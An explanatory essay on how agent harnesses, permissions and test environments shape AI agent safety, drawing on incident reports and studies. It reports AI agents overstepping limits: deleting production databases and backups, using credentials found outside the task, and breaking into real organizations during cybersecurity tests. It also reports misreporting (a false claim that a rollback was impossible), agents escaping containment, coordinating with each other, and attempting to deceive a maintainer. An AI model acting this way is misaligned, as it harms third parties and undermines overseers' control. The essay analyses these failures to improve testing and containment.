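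The weights inside the parentheses matter little, as the table shows, because boundary compliance varies much more between configurations than task performance does. The penalties for violations matter more. Halving them could raise Claude Opus 4.6's boundary score in OpenClaw from 0.34 to as much as 0.67. The ranking might not change, but an overall score of 0.41 has little meaning on its own.

The scoring also gives almost no weight to an important failure, in which an agent uses a permitted tool to open the wrong customer's record. This error doesn't reduce boundary compliance. It affects only a fifth of the score for valid actions, which is 3% of the total inside the parentheses. The low resource scores therefore reflect calls to tools that the agent shouldn't have used, although Liu and colleagues attribute them to agents using reasonable tools on the wrong resources.

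HarnessAudit applies its rules after each run and never shows them to the agents. It apparently left forbidden tools callable, since it recorded agents calling them. A harness that withheld those tools would have prevented such calls with any model. Comparing runs with and without this enforcement would therefore test more directly how far harness design can limit harm.

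## Permissions, confirmations and test environments

Many working agents, like those in HarnessAudit, have a gap between what their rules prohibit and what their code prevents.

A *stated rule* is text in the model's context, such as "never refund more than $100 without approval". The model can ignore it, and compaction can delete it. An *enforced rule* is code, or another technical restriction, that an action has to pass before it takes effect. It works regardless of what the model writes, but only for actions that pass through it.

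Suppose the shop gives the refund agent a terminal so it can search old log files. The check inside `process_refund` still rejects a $5,000 refund. But if the payment provider's key is in a file the agent can read, the agent can use the terminal to send the same request directly to the provider, and the check never runs.

| Where the shop puts the $100 rule | How a $5,000 refund could still happen |
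|---|---|
| In the model's instructions | The model ignores the rule or no longer has it in its context |
| In the refund tool | The agent contacts the provider by another route |
| In the provider's key, which can't pay out more | The agent finds a second key with wider powers |
| In an approval system outside the agent's reach | An employee approves without reading, or the agent breaks into the system |

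### Four common defects

Agents often hold credentials, such as keys or passwords, that give them more permissions than the task needs. The easiest credential to give an agent is usually one that somebody already has. An agent that handles refunds only needs to read orders and issue refunds, but if it uses the shop owner's key, it can also close the account. The extra permissions make no difference in normal use, so ordinary tests don't reveal them.

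Harnesses also require confirmation for the wrong actions. If the shop's harness requires an employee to approve every file edit, the employee may get 150 approval requests a day and stop reading them. The same harness may send a deletion request to an outside service without anyone's approval. It would be better to require approval only for actions that are hard to reverse or go beyond the task. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode reduces the number of approval requests differently, by prompting the user only after the classifier has denied three actions in a row.

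A third defect is a tool that reaches both test and production systems. A test copy of the shop's database accepts the same commands as the live one and returns similar rows. If one tool connects to both, a wrong setting or identifier can make a harmless experiment delete real orders.

A backup protects against an agent's mistake only if the agent's credential can't delete the backup. Otherwise, one request can destroy both the data and the copy.

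### Replit, July 2025

A coding agent from Replit, a platform for building and hosting apps, deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. Lemkin described the events in posts on X, where Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded.

| Step | What the model did | What the surrounding code allowed |
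|---|---|---|
| Code freeze | Received an instruction to change nothing without permission | The freeze was only text, and the agent kept its power to make changes |
| Empty query results | Treated them as a problem to fix, by the agent's later account | The agent could continue working during the freeze |
| Deletion | Ran a destructive database command without asking | The agent used for development could write to the production database |
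| Recovery | Told Lemkin that a rollback couldn't restore the data | The platform had a working rollback, which Lemkin then used |

Lemkin wrote that Replit had no way to enforce a code freeze. Masad called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not make changes.

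The model and the harness were both at fault. Separating the databases is the more dependable fix because it works even when the model misreads an empty result. But it wouldn't have prevented the false statement about the rollback. If Lemkin had believed that statement, he could have given up on data that was still recoverable.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote on X that Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database. The agent had been working in a staging environment, a copy of a system where changes are tested.

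| Step | What the model did | What the surrounding code allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Login problem in staging | Chose to fix it by deleting a storage volume | The harness didn't make the agent stop and ask |
| Search for a credential | Found a Railway key in a file unrelated to the task | The agent could read the file and use the key |
| Use of the key | Used it for a deletion, although PocketOS had created it to manage web domains | Railway's key also had the power to delete volumes |
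| Deletion | Sent the request without checking which environment the volume belonged to | Railway's interface for programs deleted the volume at once |
| Loss of backups | Took no further action | Railway kept these backups in the same volume |

All four defects contributed to this accident. The confirmation defect was subtle, because Railway did delay deletions that people requested through its dashboard. According to Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, the agent's request went through an older route that lacked the delay.

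PocketOS's own most recent usable backup was three months old. Railway later restored the data from separate disaster backups and added the delay to the older route.

In an answer Crane published, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. That is weak evidence of why it acted, but the request it sent shows that the model took a destructive step nobody had asked for. Asking first would have prevented the loss, as would a key with narrower permissions or delayed deletion. Some of these fixes lie outside the harness, since Railway's interface is part of the environment the agent acts on. So even leaving aside the model's behavior, the accident was not purely a harness failure.

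### Laboratory tests that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, three organizations reported that models had acted against real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Many such tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice machine and find hidden text called the flag. Because the model is told to attack, safety depends heavily on the boundary around the practice machines. The testers had also switched off filters that normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full abilities.

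| | Anthropic | OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute (AISI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet access | Supposed to be off, but a misconfiguration left it on | Restricted, but agents broke through | Deliberately on |
| Main consequences | Break-ins at several outside organizations | Break-ins at Hugging Face and in OpenAI's research systems | Attempts to deceive people and plant malicious code, with no evidence of real-world harm |
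| How the testers found out | A review of old transcripts | A security alert | A security alert |

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler warns that treating these failures as one kind will lead to the wrong remedies. Anthropic had to close a path it thought was already closed, OpenAI needed a stronger barrier, and AISI needed to grant less access.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the company and Irregular, the firm that supplied the test environment. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but didn't limit where they could look for the flag. Anthropic later found a fourth incident:

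- Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't find the flag on its practice target and attacked a real company with nearly the same name. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. This happened to the same company in four separate runs, although the actions varied.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it before the repository removed it, and the model used a credential from one of them to enter a security company's database.
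- An internal research model lost its target because the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It searched elsewhere and broke into an unrelated company's system, then stopped when it recognized a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to end the run. The harness's command for giving up didn't work. The model tried to give up seven more times, but it also broke into an outside system and read someone's personal information.

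OpenAI's agents had no direct internet access, but they could download software through a shared internal service that did. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the agents used previously unknown flaws in this service to reach the internet. Agents that were supposed to work separately also used the service to leave one another messages. They then entered Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the test they were taking. OpenAI's technical report says that the agents ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

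In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, a security alert led responders to one of the tests, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the service failed in early July, OpenAI blocked the known flaws and removed the shared credential from new runs. It resumed testing on July 7, and agents found another way out the next day.

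AISI, a British government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools, according to its *Incident Report*. In 10 of 122 runs, the agents took a total of 19 actions outside the scope of the test. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

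### The case for a systems failure

In July, Anthropic judged its first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had received false information about their environment, and test targets often look like real systems. Better network checks before testing, or monitoring during it, could have caught the problem. The company still believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

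Security engineers outside the labs have made similar arguments. McKerchar, in *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, calls the OpenAI case "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and draws the same lessons from Anthropic's. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, blames a lack of basic systems and harness engineering, and recommends closer monitoring of traffic into and out of the test machines.

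Haldar also objects that the agents could falsify the record of their own tool calls, which would make any later investigation unreliable. An agent shouldn't be able to edit its own log, but according to OpenAI, none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that its graders and monitors received. There was also some monitoring. The June 27 alert flagged the activity, and people let the test continue. Letting it continue was still a failure of the organization around the model, but more alerts alone wouldn't have fixed it.

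The best support for the systems reading comes from a later OpenAI test, which measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of exercise. With the harness and system prompt that OpenAI uses in its products, the rate could fall more than a hundredfold. The result is preliminary, and the two accounts differ on whether the harness was ChatGPT's or Codex's. OpenAI also changed the harness and the system prompt together, so the drop may be due more to the prompt's instructions than to rules the code enforces.

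Both companies also had automatic reviewers that they hadn't applied to these tests. Anthropic estimates that its reviewer, auto mode, would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have denied only 7% of the internal model's, possibly because its instructions allow ordinary capture-the-flag work.

### The case that the models also behaved badly

In September, Anthropic revised its verdict and concluded that the models had shown *biased reasoning*, by explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and *recklessness*, by pursuing the task even when this could cause harm. It also said that it should not have inferred what the models believed from what they wrote. The revision is more credible because a company has little commercial reason to blame its own model when it could blame a network setting.

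The case against Mythos 5 is the strongest. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then decided that the internet was simulated. Anthropic later showed each tool result from the run to separate copies of the model, without the surrounding history. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 itself clearly described its evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions.

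Anthropic also edited the transcript at two points and resampled the model's next actions. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to say it was real, but hardly changed what the model did. When one added line stated that the system was live and not a replica, the model stopped trying to upload the package by the original route, but it still looked for a simulated way to upload it in 22% of samples.

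Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it:

| What Anthropic added to the transcript | Samples in which Opus 4.7 acted against the real company |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A notice on the website prohibiting access | 23%, almost all of it only reading data |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

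A clearly stated rule would therefore probably have stopped Opus 4.7, at least for a while. Anthropic tested how long such a rule remains effective with Mythos 5. A reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope stopped the model in 90% of samples when it was the last thing in the context, but in only 40% when it came three model turns earlier. The reminder was still in the context, but the model's own continued activity seemed to outweigh it.

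The internal research model stopped on its own, but probably by luck. When researchers reran it from the point where it had stopped, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of samples. Anthropic had presented the original stop in July as a hopeful sign about newer models.

Compaction may also have affected what Mythos 5 said about its situation. When researchers paused the transcript and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it acknowledged the possibility less often as the run continued. The rate fell to near zero after the first compaction, then jumped to about 40% after the second. Anthropic doesn't explain the jump, but the change suggests that the model's stated beliefs depended partly on what the harness had left in the context.

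OpenAI's agents also sometimes recognized the problem. One wrote that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real infrastructure and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the shared message board, and the first treated this as authorization, although the agents' instructions didn't give them authority to approve each other's actions. Other agents read the same board and declined to take part, and the environment alone doesn't easily explain this difference.

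A model's biased reasoning can also weaken safeguards. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about half of Mythos 5's actions when it had no access to the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it did, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the targets were simulated.

### Applying the counterfactual tests

The systems reading explains why these incidents reached real organizations and why the same model can behave far better in a product than in a test, but not why models behaved so differently in the same situation. The second reading explains those differences, but it can't explain why a model had internet access after being told it had none.

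For Anthropic's incidents, the correction to the harness is clear, because the prompts themselves promised isolation. Closing the connection would have prevented all four. Changing the model also helped in the three that Anthropic studied in depth. Researchers gave other models the transcript just before a harmful step and sampled one turn:

| Transcript | Original model declined to proceed | Some other models |
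|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | About 23% | Opus 5, 100%; Mythos 5.1, about 85% |
| Internal research model | Near 0% | Opus 4.6, about 85%; Opus 5, near 0% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 17% | Mythos 5.1, about 82%; Opus 5, just under 50% |

By the earlier tests, these three faults were joint. The samples covered only one turn and began with another model's history, so they don't show how each model would have behaved in a full run. But a training experiment also suggests the faults were joint. Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more exercises in respecting boundaries. In simulated tests, this version averaged 2.8 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

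The harness was more to blame when it gave a model no way to stop. A working command for giving up would probably have ended the early Opus 4.6's run before any break-in, although Anthropic hasn't tested this. When Anthropic's instructions let the internal research model abandon a broken task without penalty, the model did so in every sample within four turns of losing its target.

The OpenAI case is harder to blame on a single fault in the code. In early July, OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about, but the agents found new ones and the failure returned within a day. A fully isolated environment would have contained the agents, but they would still have tried to get out. The test also put unusual pressure on the models. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board.

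AISI's incident points most strongly to the model. Internet access was part of the intended design, so removing it would add a safeguard rather than correct an error. Some prompts contained an error that made the task appear impossible without going out of scope, but agents also misbehaved in runs with the right instructions. The 122 runs also amount to a rough model-swap test. AISI's figures imply that Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The comparison is imperfect because some agents found and reused accounts left by earlier ones.

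## What tests of a model show about an agent

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes the results of safety tests, and a shop choosing a model for its refund agent may rely on them. Most of these are model-level evaluations. The argument that they can miss harness failures has four steps:

1. How often an agent behaves unsafely depends on the model, the harness and the environment together.
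2. A test measures this rate with one harness (or none) in one environment.
3. The agent in use has a different harness, and its programmers keep changing it.
4. A pass therefore doesn't carry over to the agent in use without further evidence that the differences don't matter.

Let *u*(M, H, E) be the share of unsafe runs with model M, harness H and environment E. A test of the model in harness H₀ and environment E₀ estimates *u*(M, H₀, E₀), but a shop that runs the model in harness H₁ and environment E₁ needs to know *u*(M, H₁, E₁). The two values may be close, but the test can't show whether they are because it never varied H or E.

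Li's experiment with hidden retries is good evidence that the harness affects the rate. Harnesses also keep changing. In spring 2026, Anthropic made three changes to Claude Code that made the product worse while the API stayed the same. The remaining dispute is over how much more evidence the shop needs. A few quick checks would be enough if harnesses rarely made much difference.

Conversely, a model that fails a test may be safe in a strict harness, such as one that rejects any refund until the identity check has succeeded.

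### How many runs a rare fault needs

Even a test of the right harness can miss a rare fault. Suppose a fault makes a shop's agent pay twice on one refund in 10,000. If test runs are independent, the chance that *n* runs all miss the fault is (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ.

| Test runs | Chance of missing the fault |
|---|---|
| 500 | 95% |
| 5,000 | 61% |
| 10,000 | 37% |
| 30,000 | 5% |

If an agent pays one refund in 10,000 twice, a shop that handles 2,000 refunds a day would see the error about once every five days, but a test of 500 runs would probably miss it. After 500 runs without an error, the shop can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 0.6%, which would be 12 duplicate refunds a day.

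These figures are optimistic because real faults tend to cluster. If the fault appears only when the payment provider is down, and the provider is down for 53 minutes a year, it affects about one refund in 10,000. But 30,000 test runs in one afternoon would almost certainly all take place while the provider was working. If the test uses a simulated provider that always answers at once, the fault can't appear in any number of runs.

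### Capability scores with the model held fixed

Capability tests give the clearest evidence that a test score depends on both the model and the harness. *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* (Trivedy, 2026) describes how LangChain raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 terminal tasks, from 52.8% to 66.5%, a gain of about 12 tasks. The agent used the same model, GPT-5.2-Codex, throughout.

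In the most common failure, the agent wrote a solution, reread its code, decided it looked fine and stopped. LangChain added instructions to plan, build, test and fix, and code that intercepted the agent before it finished and reminded it to check its work against the task. The new harness also listed the available folders and tools at the start, warned the agent about time limits, and suggested a new approach after repeated edits to the same file.

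The harness code may not account for all of the improvement, because LangChain also adjusted how much the model reasoned at each stage. With the highest reasoning setting throughout, the agent ran out of time on many tasks and scored 53.9%, compared with 63.6% at the next setting down. That 9.7-point difference is more than half as large as the total gain. The team also designed its changes by studying the agent's failed runs, so the improvement may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

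The harness had a larger effect on ARC-AGI-3 scores, and the mechanism is clearer. In this benchmark of puzzle games, an agent has to work out the rules by playing. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model scored 38.3% after the company changed how the harness managed context.

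The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them. It also dropped the oldest messages once the context passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI's version kept the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping messages. The model then spent less time on each move and used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but the explanation is plausible. The Claude Code caching fault also made an agent worse by deleting its reasoning.

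ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, found a similar gap when it ran the later GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses. Its *standard harness* gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it keep notes. Its *provider adapter* keeps the model's reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The table shows the scores that ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives for each reasoning setting:

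| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Raising the reasoning setting from low to maximum added 45 points in the standard harness and less than one point with the adapter. This may be because a model that loses its reasoning after each move has to spend extra effort redoing it. Someone who tested only with the standard harness would conclude that the setting matters enormously.

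ARC Prize's *Results* page lists the newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 100%. According to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), the model got that score with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and scored 70.3% with the standard one.

Readers can easily mistake a change of harness for a change of model. On the results page, GPT-5.6 scored 7.78% in July with the standard harness, and GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September with the adapter. That is a rise of 92 points, but with the standard harness both times, the rise was about 55 points.

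The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, overstates the harness's role. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% when it also had retained reasoning and compaction, so a better harness could not have produced 99.9% without a better model.

ARC Prize defends its standard harness by arguing that a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies' models. It now reports both scores with labels, because the adapter score instead measures how well a model does with the features its maker designed for it. The shop could not tell from either score how its own agent will perform, because its programmers wrote a third harness.

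### Safety scores in four setups

Capability scores don't establish that safety scores change in the same way. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested this directly with six models: Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. The questions came from four benchmarks:

- BBQ has questions about social bias, and the right answer is often that the passage doesn't say. Gringras used 800.
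- TruthfulQA has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions.
- A combined set of 500 requests from XSTest and OR-Bench checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones that look suspicious.
- A set of 500 sycophancy questions checks whether a model agrees with a user's stated opinion to please them.

Each model answered the questions directly and through three harnesses. In the *ReAct* harness, the model could reason, call a tool and read the result for up to five rounds. In the *critic* harness, a second copy of the model reviewed the answer for bias and errors, and the first could then revise it once. In the *map-reduce* harness, the model split the question into smaller ones, answered each in a separate call, and combined the answers in a final call.

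Running 2,617 questions on six models in four setups produced 62,808 responses. Gringras excluded 2,696, mostly because the wrong version of Gemini had answered, which left 60,112 evaluations. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data.

| Setup | Safe answers | Change from direct | 95% confidence interval | One extra unsafe answer per |
|---|---|---|---|---|
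| Direct | 75.9% | – | – | – |
| ReAct | 75.1% | −0.8 points | −1.2 to −0.2 | 133 questions |
| Critic | 75.0% | −0.8 points | −1.5 to −0.2 | 119 questions |
| Map-reduce | 68.6% | −7.3 points | −8.1 to −6.4 | 14 questions |

Gringras decided beforehand to treat scores within 2 points of each other as practically equivalent. ReAct and the critic met this standard on average, and only map-reduce clearly lowered the score.

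Part of the reason is that map-reduce dropped the answer options. Suppose a passage mentions a nurse and an engineer, and the question is which of them arrived late, with "Cannot be determined" as one option. The model that splits up the question receives this option, but it may write a smaller question, such as "Who arrived late?", without the options. The separate call that answers the smaller question then isn't offered the safe answer. The final call receives the original question and its options, but also the misleading answer from the separate call.

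Gringras traced this in 150 map-reduce runs. Signs of answer options appeared in the input to 75 of the calls that split up the question, but in no more than five of the calls in any position that answered the smaller questions. The next step was to add the options back to each of those calls. The table shows the number of safe answers on 200 questions from BBQ and TruthfulQA:

| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with options restored | Share of loss recovered |
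|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

The missing options explain most of the loss for Opus and none of it for Llama 4. The repair added both the options and an instruction to consider them. The rest of the loss could come from splitting up the question or from something else in the prompts.

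Two harnesses with the same architecture can produce different results. In a small test with DeepSeek on 50 BBQ questions, Gringras's map-reduce harness lowered accuracy by 28 points, while a map-reduce harness built with LangChain, which included the original question in every call, lowered it by only 4.

The lower scores may not mean that the models became less safe. Gringras compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions, and the open-ended versions scored 5 points higher for bias and 20 points higher for sycophancy. But a program scored the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones, so some of the gap may come from the scoring. A harness that changes a question's format can therefore change the score even if the model's tendencies stay the same.

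The test code can also create false findings. In a side experiment, a scoring program searched for a single capital letter and mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer. This produced a 48-point gap between two agent frameworks, which shrank to 15 points after Gringras fixed the program. In another case, the code left out the answer options, and the models appeared never to admit uncertainty. Gringras found both errors by reading the raw prompts and answers. The errors didn't affect the main results, but they show that an evaluation harness can have the same kinds of faults as an agent's harness.

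Another concern is that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, built most of the test software. Without Opus in the results, map-reduce still lowered safety by 5.6 points, but the small effects of the other two harnesses were no longer statistically significant.

### Effects that depend on the model

The averages hide large differences between models. On the sycophancy questions, map-reduce raised the average share of independent answers by only 0.4 points:

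| Model | Direct | Map-reduce | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | −16.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | +3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | −4.2 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | +1.2 |
| Llama 4 | 11.0% | 29.8% | +18.8 |
| Average | 33.8% | 34.2% | +0.4 |

Statisticians call this an *interaction*: the effect of one factor depends on another. Map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 on the same questions, so its effects on the two models differed by 35.6 points. Without an interaction, it would have shifted every model's score by about the same amount.

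When tested directly, Opus ranked first of the five models and beat Llama 4 by 38 points. With map-reduce, it ranked third and led Llama 4 by only 2.4 points. A company that chose Opus from the direct scores and then used it in this harness would have lost nearly all of that lead over Llama 4.

Gringras's partial explanation is that a model splitting up a question may repeat the user's political views or opinions in the smaller questions. Opus did this for 50% of the questions and Llama 4 for 26%. Across the models, answers were sycophantic 75% of the time when the smaller questions repeated these details and 60% of the time when they didn't. This correlation may not be causal, because the models may have repeated the details more often in questions that were already likely to produce a sycophantic answer.

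The near-zero average for the critic harness also combines gains and losses. The critic raised TruthfulQA scores by 4.1 points. On BBQ, it raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% when the passage didn't contain the answer, but lowered it from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage did. Apparently, a model under pressure to avoid bias often says it can't tell, even when the passage contains the answer.

A follow-up experiment supports this explanation. Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only the wording of the review instructions. Mild instructions changed BBQ accuracy by less than 4 points for every model. Aggressive instructions to look for bias lowered accuracy for all six, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral.

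A benchmark's average score can improve even when one model becomes less safe. Map-reduce raised the average score on the refusal benchmark by 8.4 points, partly because GPT-5.2 refused fewer harmless requests. But Llama 4 refused 83.2% of harmful requests under map-reduce, compared with 94.4% when tested directly.

### Faults that a question can't trigger

Gringras's experiment provides little evidence about most of the failures in the earlier sections, because the agents couldn't change anything outside the conversation. Their only tools were a calculator, a text search of the question and a scratchpad. Even in the ReAct harness, the agents used a tool in only about a quarter of the recorded runs.

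| Harness fault | What has to happen in the test | What happens in a question-answering test |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated payment | A tool makes a payment and its reply is late or lost | No tool has a side effect |
| Excessive permissions | The agent can reach something it shouldn't use | There is nothing to misuse |
| Hidden tool error | A tool fails and the harness omits the error | Most answers need no tool |
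| Rule lost in compaction | The context fills up | The question is short |
| Loop without a limit | The task keeps giving the agent a reason to continue | The harness stops after a few calls |
| Instruction lost in delegation | One call passes on only part of its context | Map-reduce can cause this |

To detect a retry fault, a test needs a service that can fail and a record of what the service did. Suppose a test only asks the model, "A customer's $60 kettle arrived broken. What should you do?" The model answers that it would verify the customer's identity and issue one refund of $60. That answer is right, and the model may well behave that way, but the test can't detect a network library that sends each payment request three times.

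Testing a model also doesn't uncover permission faults. A model can correctly answer that it shouldn't delete a production database, whether or not the key in its harness allows the deletion. Questioning the model would not have uncovered the excessive permissions of the key that PocketOS's agent used.

Tests with real tool use can also miss these faults if they score only the final product. For example, scores on coding benchmarks barely change when compaction drops rules, because the agent can finish the program without them.

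### Small averages

The most obvious objection is that harnesses usually make little difference. In Gringras's data, the type of harness explained 0.5% of the variance in whether an answer was safe, while the choice of benchmark explained 15.1%. Two ordinary harnesses had almost no average effect. If this is typical, a model's test results should usually be a good guide to the agent's safety.

The 0.5% is less reassuring than it looks, because the choice of model explained only 1.5% of the variance, even though it clearly matters which model the shop uses. Most of the variance, 77.6%, remained after accounting for models, harnesses, benchmarks and their pairwise interactions, because individual questions differ so much.

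A share of variance is also a poor measure of danger when each result is either safe or unsafe. The safe rates in the four setups were 75.9%, 75.1%, 75.0% and 68.6%, which gives a variance between setups of about 0.0009. An outcome that is safe 74% of the time has a total variance of 0.74 × 0.26, or about 0.19, so the differences between setups account for a little under 0.5% of it. A harness that causes one extra unsafe answer in every 14 questions can therefore explain less than 1% of the variance.

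The average also combines strong and weak effects. DeepSeek's score on TruthfulQA varied by 47.5 points across the four setups. ReAct and the critic were equivalent to direct questioning on average, but in only four of the eight harness-benchmark combinations.

The objection is partly right. When a harness gives the model the whole question and the test concerns only what the model writes, testing the model directly seems to give a reasonable first estimate. *ShellBench* also found that the model mattered far more than the harness for safety failures in agents with tools. But such studies mostly compare harnesses that work as intended, so they don't measure what happens when a harness has a bug.

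### Stronger models

Another objection is that better models will cope with bad harnesses. Xu, Wen and Li (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*. They developed harnesses by studying the failures of a small model, Qwen3-4B, in rule-based environments such as airline customer service. The harnesses explained the tools better, supplied tested procedures, blocked invalid actions and intervened when the agent got stuck.

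The new harnesses improved scores in 132 of the 144 combinations of 18 open-weight models and eight environments. Three leading models gained much less on average (2.8 points for GPT 5.5, 4.4 for Opus 4.8 and 3.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro). This suggests that strong models need less help, but the harnesses were designed around a small model's mistakes, so they were likely to help small models most anyway.

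Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, found a similar pattern when an agent processed equipment requests. The small model Gemma 4 26B scored 75.0% in a generic harness and 98.3% in one adapted to the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 97.3% in the generic harness, so it had little room to improve. Among the small models, however, the more capable ones benefited more from adaptation, apparently because a model has to be capable enough to use the help.

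Trivedy also expects that checks such as LangChain's loop detector will probably become unnecessary as models improve. That may be true of checks that compensate for a model's poor judgment, but the ARC-AGI-3 results show that even a very strong model can depend heavily on its harness. GPT-6 Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard harness, yet its best score rose another 37 points with the adapter.

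A better model probably helps more when the fault leaves a trace in the context. A strong model can detect a tool result that looks wrong, or check a payment record before trying again. But if the network library sends a second request before the model receives a reply, that request leaves no trace in the context, which is why the stronger models in Li's experiment lost most of their advantage when retries were hidden.

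A more capable model can make a weak harness more dangerous. OpenAI's agents escaped their test environment by finding unknown flaws in it, and a weaker model might have stayed inside.

### Testing inside the product

Developers could avoid much of the problem by testing the model in the harness they sell. OpenAI recommends this in its account of ARC-AGI-3, arguing that tests should use the same settings as ChatGPT and Codex. Gringras writes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use harnesses when they test for dangerous capabilities, but that the bias, truthfulness and sycophancy scores companies publish with a new model still come from questioning the model directly, without a harness.

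Product tests can also correct results that make a model look more dangerous than it is, as OpenAI found when it repeated its cybersecurity exercise with the product's harness and system prompt.

This is a good response for a company that sells a complete agent, but it is less helpful for the refund shop, which buys access to a model and writes its own harness. The shop would learn no more about its 30-second wait from a test in Codex than from a test with no harness. Product tests also become outdated when the product changes. Anthropic's reviews and automated tests missed the Claude Code caching fault because it appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour.

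A company also has an incentive to choose the settings that score best. That is reasonable if customers get the same settings, but they may not. OpenAI's older API doesn't retain reasoning the way its newer one does, so a developer who still uses the older one could get a much less capable agent than they would expect from the published score. ARC Prize publishes both results, which is a sensible compromise.

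### What a fair test would be

What counts as a fair test depends on what the tester wants to know:

| Question | What to test |
|---|---|
| Which model does better under equal conditions? | Several models in one simple harness |
| How safe is this agent? | The model and harness that customers will use |
| How much does the harness matter? | Several models, each in several harnesses |

To find out how safe its own agent is, the shop needs to test it with the version of the harness that customers will use and the same model settings, tools and permissions. People often rely on tests of the model instead. The shop can use a simulated payment provider, but it has to behave like the real one, including when the real one is slow or loses a reply. The tester should then compare the payment record with what the customer was owed, because the agent's final message would look the same after one refund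 or two.

The test also has to create the conditions in which the harness could fail. If the provider's reply arrives after 40 seconds in every run, the double refund will appear in the first run. Twenty runs like this would reveal more about the retry code than 30,000 runs with a fast provider. They wouldn't show how often customers are refunded twice, though, because that also depends on how often the real provider is slow.

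Gringras recommends checking how many of the calls in a multi-step harness receive the safety instructions. The shop can do this by saving the context of every call and searching for "verify identity before any refund". If a subagent with the refund tool never receives that sentence, the shop can find the fault before a bad refund happens. The model may still ignore an instruction it receives, so this check can't replace the test of behavior.

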